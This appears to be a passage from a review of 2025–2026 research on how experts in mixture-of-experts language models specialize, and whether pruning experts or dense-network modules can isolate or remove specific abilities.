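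The experts used overlapped by about 60 percent both when different models solved the same problem and when the same model solved different problems. The overlap was much higher only when the same model solved the same problem repeatedly. A model's way of writing, or of approaching a problem, seems to affect the routing about as much as the problem does. All of the problems were mathematical, so the experiment doesn't show whether mathematics and law use different experts. But the results make it unlikely that a developer could find experts for one kind of mathematical problem just by collecting solutions to it.

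The experts a model uses to read a question are also a poor guide to the experts it will use to write the answer. The researchers gave a model called Ling-mini pairs of requests, such as two requests to explain the same idea, one in plain language and one in mathematical language. The model used almost identical experts to read both requests in a pair. Once it began to write, the experts stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the researchers couldn't tell from the requests which pairs would diverge.

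In the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly the same experts until the model started its answer. The researchers suspect this is because the model opens its replies in a fixed format, and its last layers are already preparing those opening tokens. They saw no similar overlap in a model that doesn't write out its reasoning first. Many studies record expert use only while the model reads the prompt, so they can miss the differences that matter most to someone who wants to limit what a model writes.

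### What routing counts can prove

Counting how many tokens the router sends to each expert can settle some questions. If the router sends none of a text's tokens to an expert, an operator can switch that expert off without changing the model's output on that text. An expert that processes the same share of tokens in law, biology and poetry isn't reserved for any of them.

An expert can have a strong preference for one subject and still mostly process text about others. Suppose 2 percent of a model's text is legal and an expert has a preference of 5 for law. Legal text then makes up only 10 percent of the tokens it processes. A developer who deleted the expert to remove legal knowledge might do more damage to the model's performance on other subjects than to its legal knowledge.

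The counts also don't show what an expert does with a token. It may add essential information to the hidden state, or information that another expert also adds. An expert that processes one token in a thousand may supply the dosage of a drug, while a frequently used one may mostly handle commas. To find out, researchers have to change the routing, as Bandarkar and colleagues did, or remove the expert and test what the model has lost.

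Attention blocks and shared experts process every token, so their preference for every subject is exactly 1, however much knowledge of law or medicine they contain.

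## If not whole subjects, what do experts specialize in?

An expert that processes text on many subjects may still specialize in a small task, such as closing brackets, that comes up in all of them. Several groups looked for such specialties in 2026 and reached different conclusions. They found specialization in single experts with narrow tasks, in experts that each combine unrelated tasks, in neurons spread across many experts, or in the path a token takes through several layers.

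### Superposition

A neuron is one of the numbers that an expert or feed-forward block computes internally. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore can't interpret the network one neuron at a time, as they could if one neuron were active only for Java code and another only for drug dosages.

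The usual explanation is superposition: a network can store more concepts than it has neurons. Nelson Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks in 2022. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents three concepts by these pairs of values:

- Java: (1, 0)
- dosages: (−0.5, 0.87)
- rivers: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the neurons' values by that concept's pair and adds up the results. If the text is only about Java, this gives 1 for Java and −0.5 for the others, and the network can discard negative results. If Java and dosages occur together, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87), and each concept registers at only half strength. Superposition therefore works well for concepts that rarely occur together. Deleting the second neuron would leave dosages and rivers with the same value, −0.5, so the network could no longer tell them apart.

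Experts might reduce this problem, because concepts that the router sends to different experts can't interfere with each other. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, using tiny networks that compressed 100 features into 20 neurons and then restored them. A dense network stored the most features per neuron, and dividing the same 20 neurons among 4, 10 or 20 experts brought the number steadily closer to one. The dense network restored its input more accurately, but this advantage shrank as the number of experts grew.

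### Narrow tasks

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in 12 real language models. They chose 58 concepts from four areas: parts of speech, computer code, ordinary text and LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept, and trained a simple classifier to recognize it from the activity of between 1 and 64 of the model's neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron is more or less dedicated to the concept.

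They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases detected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In mixtures of experts, a single neuron often did nearly as well as 64 neurons, while in dense models it did much worse than 64. OLMoE even beat a dense relative that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Neurons were less clear in Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts at a time, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth.

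The comparison favours mixtures, however. The researchers reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, while a dense model has only one block per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. The result is good evidence that mixtures contain some very clear neurons, but weaker evidence about the typical neuron.

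Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe whole experts. They collected the 20 passages in which an expert made its largest addition to the hidden state and asked a language model to summarize its job in a sentence. A second language model used that sentence to sort new passages into ones where the expert was active and ones where it wasn't. Most experts scored above 0.8 on F1. The descriptions were often very specific:

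| Expert | Its apparent job |
|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Chemical and biological suffixes such as "-amine" |
| OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Patent and legal citations |
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closing brackets and other structures in LaTeX |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, layer 15, expert 0 | Continuing a phrase after words such as "and" and "or" |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44, expert 12 | Iranian provinces, counties and districts |

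The legal expert comes closest to specializing in a whole subject, but Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts mostly perform fine-grained tasks. To test this, they sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how much the words each expert promoted differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was largest with 5,000 groups, which they took as evidence that the tasks are narrow. This evidence is weak because merging groups can only hide differences, so a finer grouping tends to show a larger difference whatever the experts do.

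They also wrote new sentences to match the descriptions. For example, an expert that completes idioms should promote "room" after "the elephant in the". In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. In sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80 percent of the time, but OLMoE uses only 8 of 64 experts for each token, so a random expert would be left out about 88 percent of the time anyway.

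### Unrelated features in one expert

Lasy and colleagues argue that most experts have several largely unrelated specialties. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. The method is meant to undo superposition, so that each feature stands for one concept.

For each expert, the study picked the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. It used a language model to describe the features, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters. The features of an expert with one coherent specialty should all fall into one cluster, while unrelated features should occupy about 16.6 clusters by chance. Experts' features occupied an average of 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE's last layer. One expert's description covered C and C++ preprocessor directives as well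 as herbs and spices, and another's covered medical conditions and electronic components.

Superposition may explain such combinations. Text rarely contains both preprocessor directives and herbs, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Load balancing over small batches may also contribute by splitting each subject among many experts. However, an expert that covers 11 clusters may not have 11 unrelated specialities. A programming expert could cover several neighbouring clusters, and the count doesn't reflect how similar they are.

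Lasy and colleagues also had a language model use their descriptions of the experts to predict when each one would be active. The predictions had an average F1 of 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. In the same test, the method of Herbst and colleagues, who had reported 0.8, scored only 0.38 and 0.31.

Much of this gap comes from the tests. Half of the passages in Herbst and colleagues' test were positive, so a model that always answered "active" would score 0.67. In the later test, only 15 percent were positive, so always answering "active" would score 0.26. Herbst and colleagues also took their positive passages from those where an expert had its strongest effect, and these may be more alike than the other passages it processes. But even the newer descriptions are unreliable. Predictions based on one version for gpt-oss-20b caught 64 percent of the positive passages, but more than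 half of the passages flagged were not positive.

### Inputs and outputs

An expert may receive tokens for many reasons but have a large effect on only a few kinds. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, therefore applied sparse autoencoders to the output of an expert layer. Since that output is a weighted sum, they could calculate exactly how much each expert contributed to a feature:

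activation = Σ *Gⱼ*(*w* · *Eⱼ*) + *b*

Here *Eⱼ* is an expert's output, *Gⱼ* is its weight from the router, and *w* and *b* are the numbers that define the feature.

In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51 percent of its activation on average, although the expert with the highest router weight received only 23 percent of the total weight. So a few experts usually supply most of a feature's activation, even when eight are active. The researchers listed the features to which each expert generally contributed at least 20 percent and had a language model describe a sample of them. For expert 50, 86.7 percent of the descriptions concerned Java. For another expert, 78.6 percent concerned front-end web development, and for a third, 78.1 percent concerned geometry.

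These experts are much more coherent than the ones Lasy and colleagues describe, though the researchers chose them as examples. Expert 72 in the same layer combined algorithms with exercise and health. A language model grouped all 128 experts by their labels, putting 28 under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning. Another 36 dealt with things like punctuation, language and names, which aren't subjects.

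### Neurons scattered over many experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found that subjects show up more clearly in neurons than in experts. They ran chat, mathematics, medical text, Chinese text and code through six models and calculated each neuron's importance for each kind of text:

importance = √(Σ (*p* · *a*)²) × |*w*|

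For each token, *p* is the weight that the router gives the neuron's expert and *a* is the neuron's activation. The length |*w*| measures how strongly the neuron affects the expert's output.

The researchers selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer, which in Qwen3-30B-A3B means 6,144 out of 98,304. When they used two samples of text from the same domain, the selections shared 58 to 74 percent of their neurons, depending on the model. Selections from different domains shared 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent expected for random selections. The format of the text also mattered, since selections from multiple-choice questions and longer written answers in the same domain shared only about 35 percent, averaged over several selection sizes.

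The researchers then looked at exclusive neurons, those selected for only one domain. They called an expert enriched for a domain if it held more of that domain's exclusive neurons than chance would explain. For example, if medicine accounts for 10 percent of the exclusive neurons in a layer but 30 percent of those in one expert, that expert is probably enriched for medicine. On average, 13 to 23 percent of experts were enriched for a given domain, and those experts held 66 to 83 percent of the domain's exclusive neurons.

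This explains how an expert can be used more for one subject without being exclusive to it. The router sends an enriched expert more text from a particular domain, but the expert also contains neurons that serve other domains. Only 28 to 40 percent of a domain's selected neurons were exclusive to it, so most of the neurons that matter to one domain also matter to at least one other.

Zhou and colleagues used their scores to shrink models by deleting the neurons that mattered least across 11 domains. With three-quarters of the experts' neurons left, the six models kept 91 to 98 percent of their performance. With half left, four models kept 83 to 88 percent, but Qwen3-30B-A3B kept only 61 percent. On that model, a published method that removes whole experts kept 77 percent.

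That Qwen model had almost lost the ability to program, scoring 4 percent on a set of short Python problems. When the researchers instead chose which half of the neurons to keep using only text that involved writing out answers, the score rose to 66.8 percent, and the model kept 80 percent of its performance on multiple-choice questions. One selection of neurons can preserve an ability that another of the same size almost eliminates. But the researchers were trying to keep abilities, and removing one on purpose while sparing the rest is a harder test.

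A map of important neurons also has to be made late in training. The correlation between OLMoE's neuron rankings at the first and last pretraining checkpoints studied was only 0.34. The rankings barely changed after the first stage of fine-tuning, so a map made at that point would probably remain useful.

### Paths through several layers

An expert that does several unrelated jobs is easier to interpret when we also know which experts processed the same token in other layers. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) tracked 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and recorded the top-scoring expert in each layer. Colons that introduced a type in Python code, opened a list, or separated hours from minutes took visibly different paths.

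They explain this by splitting the hidden state into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that doesn't. The first part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99 percent of the time, but the next layer's only about 35 percent. The second part predicted the next layer's expert 65 to 75 percent of the time. Each layer's router therefore sorts tokens by different information, and the rough sortings from several layers combine into a precise one.

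In gpt-oss-20b, the researchers grouped tokens that had the same top expert in every layer from 8 to 16. One group contained the English word "overseas" and Chinese words with the same meaning, and another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages. Their coherence isn't surprising, because nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, so sharing a whole path is a far stricter condition than sharing one expert. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* reports, though, that tokens concentrate on a small fraction of the possible paths, even in an ordinary model.

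However, a developer could not delete the experts on one path without disrupting a great many other paths, because each expert in those nine layers lies on about 1.1 trillion of the possible paths.

### Does it matter which expert a token gets?

Describing what experts specialize in is of little use if any of them could replace any other. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested whether experts are interchangeable by forcing tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B onto chosen paths. When they sent a colon from Python code down the path for clock times, the share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9 to 79 percent. A random path reduced it to 2 percent.

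Subjects were harder to control. A path based on Chinese words for religion raised the probability of English religious words to seven times what a random path produced, but that was still only 0.83 percent, and the text the model wrote hardly changed. Of nine concepts, only religion and money responded strongly. Law responded weakly, and medicine did not respond reliably. Forcing the model to use a random expert instead of the religion expert did not have the same effect, so the choice of expert mattered. But when the researchers removed a single expert that the router had chosen without being forced, they found no reliable loss specific to the concept.

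Other experiments also suggest that experts have distinct effects but can often cover for one another:

- Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, built a small model with 8,192 extremely simple experts. They judged about 15 percent to have a single clear meaning and 65 percent to be moderately polysemantic. Blocking one geographic expert cut the probability of geographic words by 23 percent, while blocking a random expert did nothing. Blocking their experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect either, because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts.
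- Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, disrupted a model's recall of facts, such as where a road is, and then restored the contribution of one expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert supplied 51 percent of the recovery that its whole layer could produce. In Mixtral, no such expert stood out, and only the pair that the router had chosen did better than other pairs.
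- Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed experts at individual tokens in three models. An expert's average usage, weight or activation didn't reliably predict how much its removal would matter. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE that they tested, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the prediction error by the equivalent of at most 9 percent in perplexity. In the last layer, the figure was 54 percent.

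The factual expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B fits the narrow-task account fairly well. It was active for at least half of a varied set of facts, so it seems to help with recall regardless of subject.

### How far the measures explain the disagreement

The choice of model can't explain all of the disagreement, because Herbst, Zhuo, Zhou, Ye and their colleagues all studied Qwen3-30B-A3B. The choice of measure explains much more, because different measures can give different but correct descriptions of the same expert. Suppose an expert receives 700 common words and barely changes them, 200 tokens of Java and changes them a lot, and 100 tokens from recipes and changes them moderately. Its 20 strongest passages would all be Java. The features that lead the router to choose it would include both Java and cooking. A ranking of neurons might assign some of its neurons to code and others to something else.

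Researchers have not settled whether most experts have one main theme or many. Zhuo and colleagues found that most experts' features concentrate on a few themes, while Lasy and colleagues found them widely scattered. However, one group studied experts' inputs and the other their outputs, and they used different models. The studies agree that experts do specialize, mostly in something narrower than a school subject.

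Herbst and colleagues expect experts to become clearer as models use a smaller fraction of them at a time. But better models won't necessarily have more specialized experts. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* introduces an index that uses sparse autoencoders to measure how much experts specialize by meaning. The index didn't move in one direction during training, and it didn't keep rising as models got better at predicting text.

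### A Java expert is not a Java service

An expert with an easily identified function may still do far less than a service. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets has a function that people can describe and test, but nobody would want to buy it alone. A Java programming service has to understand the request, choose an algorithm, and write correct punctuation, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B other experts appear to specialize in these tasks.

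Other experts may also do much of the work that one expert specializes in. Java accounted for 86.7 percent of the features sampled from Zhuo and colleagues' expert 50, but only 1.9 percent of those from the other 127 experts. In a sample of 2,000 features per expert, that would be about 1,730 Java features in expert 50 and about 4,800 in the others combined. Many of the 4,800 may be minor or duplicates, but deleting expert 50 to remove the model's knowledge of Java could still leave most of its Java features in place.

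## Can experts in an ordinary model be used alone or removed?

Developers already delete experts from trained models, which is called pruning, mainly to save memory. An operator normally keeps all of a model's experts in memory, so a model with half as many experts may fit on half as many chips.

Most pruning studies test whether the smaller model can still do the job it was kept for. That doesn't show whether pruning has removed a dangerous ability. If a model stores all its chemistry knowledge twice, for example, deleting either copy saves memory, but the model can still pass a chemistry exam.

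### How developers choose which experts to delete

A developer runs sample text, called calibration text, through the model, scores each expert, and deletes the ones with the lowest scores. The simplest score is the number of tokens the router sends to an expert. Another is the total weight the router gives it. Newer methods also measure the size of the expert's output, because an expert with a high weight hardly changes the hidden state if its output is close to zero.

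Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, average this contribution over only the *n* tokens that the expert processed:

score = (1/*n*) Σ *G*(*x*) |*E*(*x*)|

Here *G*(*x*) is the expert's weight and |*E*(*x*)| is the length of its output as a vector. The average is meant to protect experts that the router rarely uses but that have a large effect when it does. Suppose a layer has three experts, and each has the same weight and output size for every token it processes:

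| Expert | Tokens | Weight | Output size | Total weight | Total contribution | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.10 |
| B | 50 | 0.2 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 1.60 |
| C | 400 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 120 | 60 | 0.15 |

A developer who counts tokens or adds up weights would delete B. One who adds up contributions would delete C, and one who uses REAP would delete A.

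All these scores can mislead because they measure how much an expert is used or how much it changes the hidden state, not whether the change helps. A large output may repeat what another expert adds. Engmann and colleagues found that average scores don't predict which expert matters at a given token. They think pruning works anyway because the earlier layers have so many redundant experts that almost any choice looks harmless. That may be true when only a few experts are removed, but the choice matters a lot when half are removed.

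The loss from deleting an expert also depends on how the layer weights the remaining ones. Suppose a router gives four experts weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and uses the top two. If a developer deletes the first, the second and third take over. They can keep their weights of 0.3 and 0.2, or the developer can rescale the three remaining weights to sum to 1, which raises those two to 0.5 and 0.33. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) found that this rescaling, a common choice, lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 8.5 points in two models whose routers had not been trained with it. Part of a measured loss may therefore come from the method of deletion, regardless of what the expert had learned.

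### Does the remaining model still work?

The best evidence that a model can do a job with only half its experts comes from Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*. They pruned DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. For each domain, they scored each expert by adding up its contributions on 25 sample problems with the model's own answers, giving more weight to tokens whose hidden states the experts changed most. They then kept the 128 highest-scoring experts in each layer. The table compares this method with three simpler ways of choosing half the experts. Scores are percentages, and the average covers all eight tests.

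| Test | Full model | Random half | Most used half | Highest total weight | Dong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 77.1 | 8.3 | 19.3 | 70.1 | 79.2 |
| Programming | 63.3 | 21.0 | 36.1 | 47.6 | 61.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 70.9 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 63.8 | 70.1 |
| Medical licensing exam | 92.7 | 57.7 | 61.5 | 80.4 | 91.7 |
| Finance | 82.1 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 66.5 | 78.8 |
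| Average | 67.2 | 17.4 | 31.6 | 56.5 | 66.6 |

Here, each domain gets its own half of the experts. When a single half was chosen for all the domains together, the average score was 61.5. When only a quarter of the experts were kept, chosen separately for each domain, the average fell to 45.2 and the medical score to 26.6. Half of DeepSeek-R1 is still a network of more than 300 billion parameters, far from a small, bounded specialist.

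REAP gave similar results on programming. Lasby and colleagues used it to delete half the experts in Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large programming model, and the model's average score on standard programming tests fell only from 63.6 to 61.9 percent. Deleting the least used half instead reduced the average to 1 percent. In Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, REAP lowered the programming score only from 63.1 to 62.4 percent, but it lowered the score on multiple-choice questions from 78.0 to 64.3 percent.

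Which abilities survive depends heavily on the calibration text, which is used to choose the experts to remove. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text, programming scores collapsed, in some models to zero. Dong and colleagues got the same result with DeepSeek-R1, which then solved no competition problems. Ali and colleagues used general text to choose a quarter of the experts in three smaller models, and replaced each chosen expert with its average output. The models kept 92 to 97 percent of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5 to 65 percent of their score on school maths problems and at most 17 percent on programming. Multiple-choice tests can hide damage because the model only has to rank a few given answers, whereas one mistake can spoil a long solution. When Ali and colleagues chose experts using maths problems instead, one of these models kept 97 percent of its maths score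 with half its experts replaced.

Pruning allows a limited kind of separate testing. A pruned model is complete, so anyone can test it and rely on the results for that model. Those results don't predict how the same experts behave inside the full model, where the router would often choose experts that the pruned model lacks. The pruned model also still needs all the attention blocks and hundreds or thousands of experts, and no single expert did useful work alone in any of these studies.

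### Super experts

Some experts are essential for every task. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, deleted three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the model answered without reasoning first, its score on school maths problems fell from 89.6 to 42.4 percent. When it reasoned first, its score on a harder maths test fell from 88 to 1.4 percent, and it usually repeated itself until it reached its length limit. Deleting ten of DeepSeek-R1's 15,677 experts lowered its average on five difficult tests from 75.6 to 1.8 percent. Deleting the same number of experts at random barely changed either model's scores.

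The three experts in the Qwen model are in consecutive early layers, and their main function is to change how the model processes the first token of a text, whatever the text's subject. The router gives them very high weights for that token, and they add a few extremely large numbers to its hidden state. Because the hidden state is a running sum, these numbers persist through nearly all the later layers, where they make the attention blocks direct most of their attention to the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A common explanation is that attention weights have to add up to 1, so a block has to direct its attention somewhere harmless when the earlier text contains nothing useful. Removing the three experts reduced attention to the first token by about 90 percent, which disrupted how every later layer combined information.

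Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, seem to have found the super expert in Mixtral by a different method. They deleted many different combinations of experts and calculated each expert's average effect on how well the model did arithmetic, identified languages and named capital cities. One expert in an early layer, with the same number as the one Su and colleagues identified, mattered for all three tasks. Deleting it reduced average accuracy by 16 percent, while deleting the other seven experts in its layer made no significant difference. On school maths problems, deleting one important expert did about as much damage as deleting the 70 least useful ones.

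Super experts may help explain why some pruning methods fail so badly. If a developer deletes a random half of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, all three super experts survive only one time in eight. Ali and colleagues traced the failure of pruning by usage counts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite to a single super expert. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V2 lost all language ability with only a random half of its experts but did nearly as well with the even-numbered half as with the best selection. Perhaps the even-numbered half included the experts that the rest of the model depends on.

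A fault in three of these small experts can ruin the model's work on every subject, which would not happen with separate services. So if deleting an expert destroys a model's maths, that alone is poor evidence that the expert specialized in maths.

### Is the deleted ability gone?

Large models can lose many heavily used experts and still do the task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei tested this in *ReviveMoE* because a chip failure can make the experts on that chip unavailable. They switched off the experts that DeepSeek-V3 used most on each test, and compared this with switching off experts at regular intervals.

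| Experts lost | School maths, most used | School maths, regular intervals | MMLU, most used | MMLU, regular intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 64.1 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| 1/32 | 65.0 | 63.5 | 83.5 | 84.3 |
| 1/8 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 80.3 | 82.3 |
| 1/4 | 31.8 | 53.4 | 76.0 | 79.1 |
| 1/2 | 11.1 | 52.3 | 58.4 | 79.1 |

Removing the most used half of the experts nearly eliminated the model's ability to do school maths, so those experts clearly mattered for it. But Li and colleagues chose the experts separately for each test and didn't report how the model did on other subjects without its maths experts, so removing them may have harmed those subjects too. The targeting was also crude, because they switched off experts with the same numbers in every layer, even though experts that share a number in different layers are unrelated.

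Dong and colleagues tested for selectivity. For each of maths, science and programming, they listed the 128 experts per layer with the highest weights, then deleted those on only one subject's list.

| Experts deleted | Maths | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Maths only | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Programming only | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

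The losses are quite selective, which is evidence of specialization, but they are small. Guessing would score about 25 percent on the science test, so the model without its science experts kept about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. The experts that several subjects share seem to be enough to maintain most of the model's performance.

The half-size model in which Dong and colleagues tried to preserve maths ability still scored 46 percent on programming and 58 percent on finance, which they had not tried to preserve. It therefore would not qualify as a service limited to maths. However, its score on carrying out tasks on a computer fell from 40.5 to 3.5 percent.

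Even experts that appear to serve only one kind of input may not be needed for it. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) tested this on models that process both images and text. In Gemma-4-26B-A4B, removing the 123 experts used only for images lowered the average on five tests by one point, the same as removing 123 experts at random. Removing heavily used image experts that also served text lowered it by 13.5 points. A developer who tried to remove the model's image ability by deleting the most obvious candidates, the image-only experts, would therefore have left it almost intact.

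Single facts are hard to delete too. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked two models the same obscure questions in many languages. For each question, they looked for experts that the model used more when it answered correctly than when it failed, excluding experts that were important for many questions. Switching off about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts made the model fail in over 40 percent of cases, but it still answered correctly in most of the other cases. The method applies only to facts that a model knows in some languages and not in others, and the researchers expect better-known facts to be stored more redundantly.

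A low score after experts are removed may also mean that the model can't use knowledge it still contains. When Wang, Xu and colleagues switched off the most used experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of questions the model left unanswered rose from 3 percent to between 36 and 38 percent, which accounted for much of the lost accuracy. *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs* (2025) reports that deleting experts mainly damages a model's ability to follow instructions, and that a few worked examples in the prompt, or some fine-tuning, can restore much of its performance. Examples in a prompt don't change the model's parameters, so any ability they restore was still in the model.

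Deleting experts can also remove things a developer wanted to keep, such as safety training, which can depend on relatively few experts. *SafeStart* (2026) addresses the loss of safety when a model runs with fewer active experts.

Developers can instead try to erase knowledge by further training, which researchers call unlearning. In a mixture of experts, this may only teach the router to avoid the experts that hold the knowledge. According to *GRIP* (2026), someone with access to the parameters can then recover some of it from the unused experts. Preventing this change in the router reduced recovery from 11 to 3 percent. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) also cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which later fine-tuning on unrelated material brought erased knowledge back.

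Pruning has one advantage over unlearning because it deletes parameters. But it removes an ability cleanly only if that ability depends on the deleted parameters alone, and nothing in ordinary training makes a model store abilities that way.

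## Do networks without experts divide into modules on their own?

Experts may be the wrong place to look for modules, because designers fix the boundaries between them before training. If groups of neurons in a dense model specialize during training, those groups might match tasks better than experts do. But nobody has labelled these groups, so researchers first have to find them, and what they find depends on how they draw the boundaries.

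### Clusters of connections

One method looks only at the weights, the parameters that set how strongly one neuron affects another. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used a standard algorithm to divide a network into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. They scored each division with a measure called the normalized cut:

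n-cut = Σ *W*(*Xᵢ*, rest) / vol(*Xᵢ*)

Here *W*(*Xᵢ*, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave group *Xᵢ*, and vol(*Xᵢ*) is the sum of the connection strengths of every neuron in the group, which counts internal connections twice. Suppose two groups each have internal connections with a total strength of 4, and the connections between them have a total strength of 2. Each group contributes 2/10, so the n-cut is 0.4. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.2, so roughly 20 percent of a group's connection strength leads outside it.

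Any network with a few strong weights and many weak ones will have some clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and compared the trained network with the shuffled versions. In one test, they trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits, then deleted 90 percent of the weights. The training used dropout, which randomly switches neurons off. When the neurons were divided into four groups, all ten networks were more clusterable than every one of their 320 shuffled versions. Large image classifiers trained by other researchers passed a similar test.

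The difference was small, however. The n-cut averaged 1.84 for the ten trained networks and 2.04 for the shuffled ones, so about 46 percent of a group's connection strength led outside it in the trained networks, compared with 51 percent in the shuffled ones. The researchers' earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

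Clusters seem to form partly because some computations don't depend on each other. Filan and colleagues trained some networks to recognize and add pairs of unrelated digits. Relative to their shuffled versions, these networks were more clusterable than networks trained on pairs of the same digit. But the method doesn't show what any cluster does, and the experiments covered only image classifiers.

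### The weights that a task needs

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network and gave every weight a switch. They trained the switches on one task, with a penalty for each weight left on, so that only the weights the task needed stayed on. Inverting this set of switches, called a mask, deletes those weights and keeps all the others.

They first trained networks to both add and multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. The two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle layers, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

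Another network had to add two separate pairs of numbers. It could have used the same weights for both, but it learned addition separately for each pair. When Csordás and colleagues deleted the weights needed for the first pair, accuracy on that pair fell from 100 to 20 percent, while accuracy on the second pair was still 94 percent. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, also learned addition twice. After the deletion, its accuracy was 2 percent on the first pair and 100 percent on the second.

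This removal is unusually clean, but it removes the wrong thing for a developer who wants a network that can't add. Similarly, correcting an error in one copy would not correct it in the other.

The researchers also found weights that served single categories in image classifiers. Deleting the weights for aeroplanes barely affected other categories, but it made the networks mistake aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

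All these networks were small. Training a mask can also find subnetworks that do a task well even in a network with random, untrained weights, as Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2020. The inverted masks are therefore better evidence, since they show what the network loses when a subnetwork is removed.

### Neurons that fire together

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied a larger language model, Google's T5, which is dense. They divided the neurons of each feed-forward block into 16 groups, putting neurons that tended to be active together in the same group. This didn't change the model's computation.

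They then tested 576 narrow functions: 529 distinctions between two senses of a word, 39 kinds of fact, and 8 language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For each function, they selected the 1 percent of neurons in a layer whose activity best predicted the right answer. They called a group functional if it had significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance.

| Type of function | Functional groups when neurons are grouped at random | Functional groups when neurons are grouped by activity |
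|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 25.2% | 33.8% |
| Facts | 6.1% | 21.4% |
| Language tasks | 0.7% | 12.0% |

A single neuron often helps with many similar distinctions, so a random group of neurons that contains a few of these scores well on all of those distinctions and can look functional. This effect explains most of the apparent specialization in word senses but very little of it in language tasks.

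The groups also affected what the model could do. Zhang and colleagues divided the neurons more finely and added noise to the task-related groups in the last four layers. Disturbing 10 percent of the groups in those layers, or about 3 percent of the groups in the whole model, lowered performance to roughly chance. They had chosen these groups using four tasks, but performance also fell on five others, so the groups seem to support language tasks in general, somewhat like the super experts that every subject depends on.

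A different grouping method might have produced different modules. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, found little agreement between groups based on what neurons respond to and groups based on what they affect. Studies of experts' inputs and outputs showed a similar disagreement, so a network may not have one correct set of modules.

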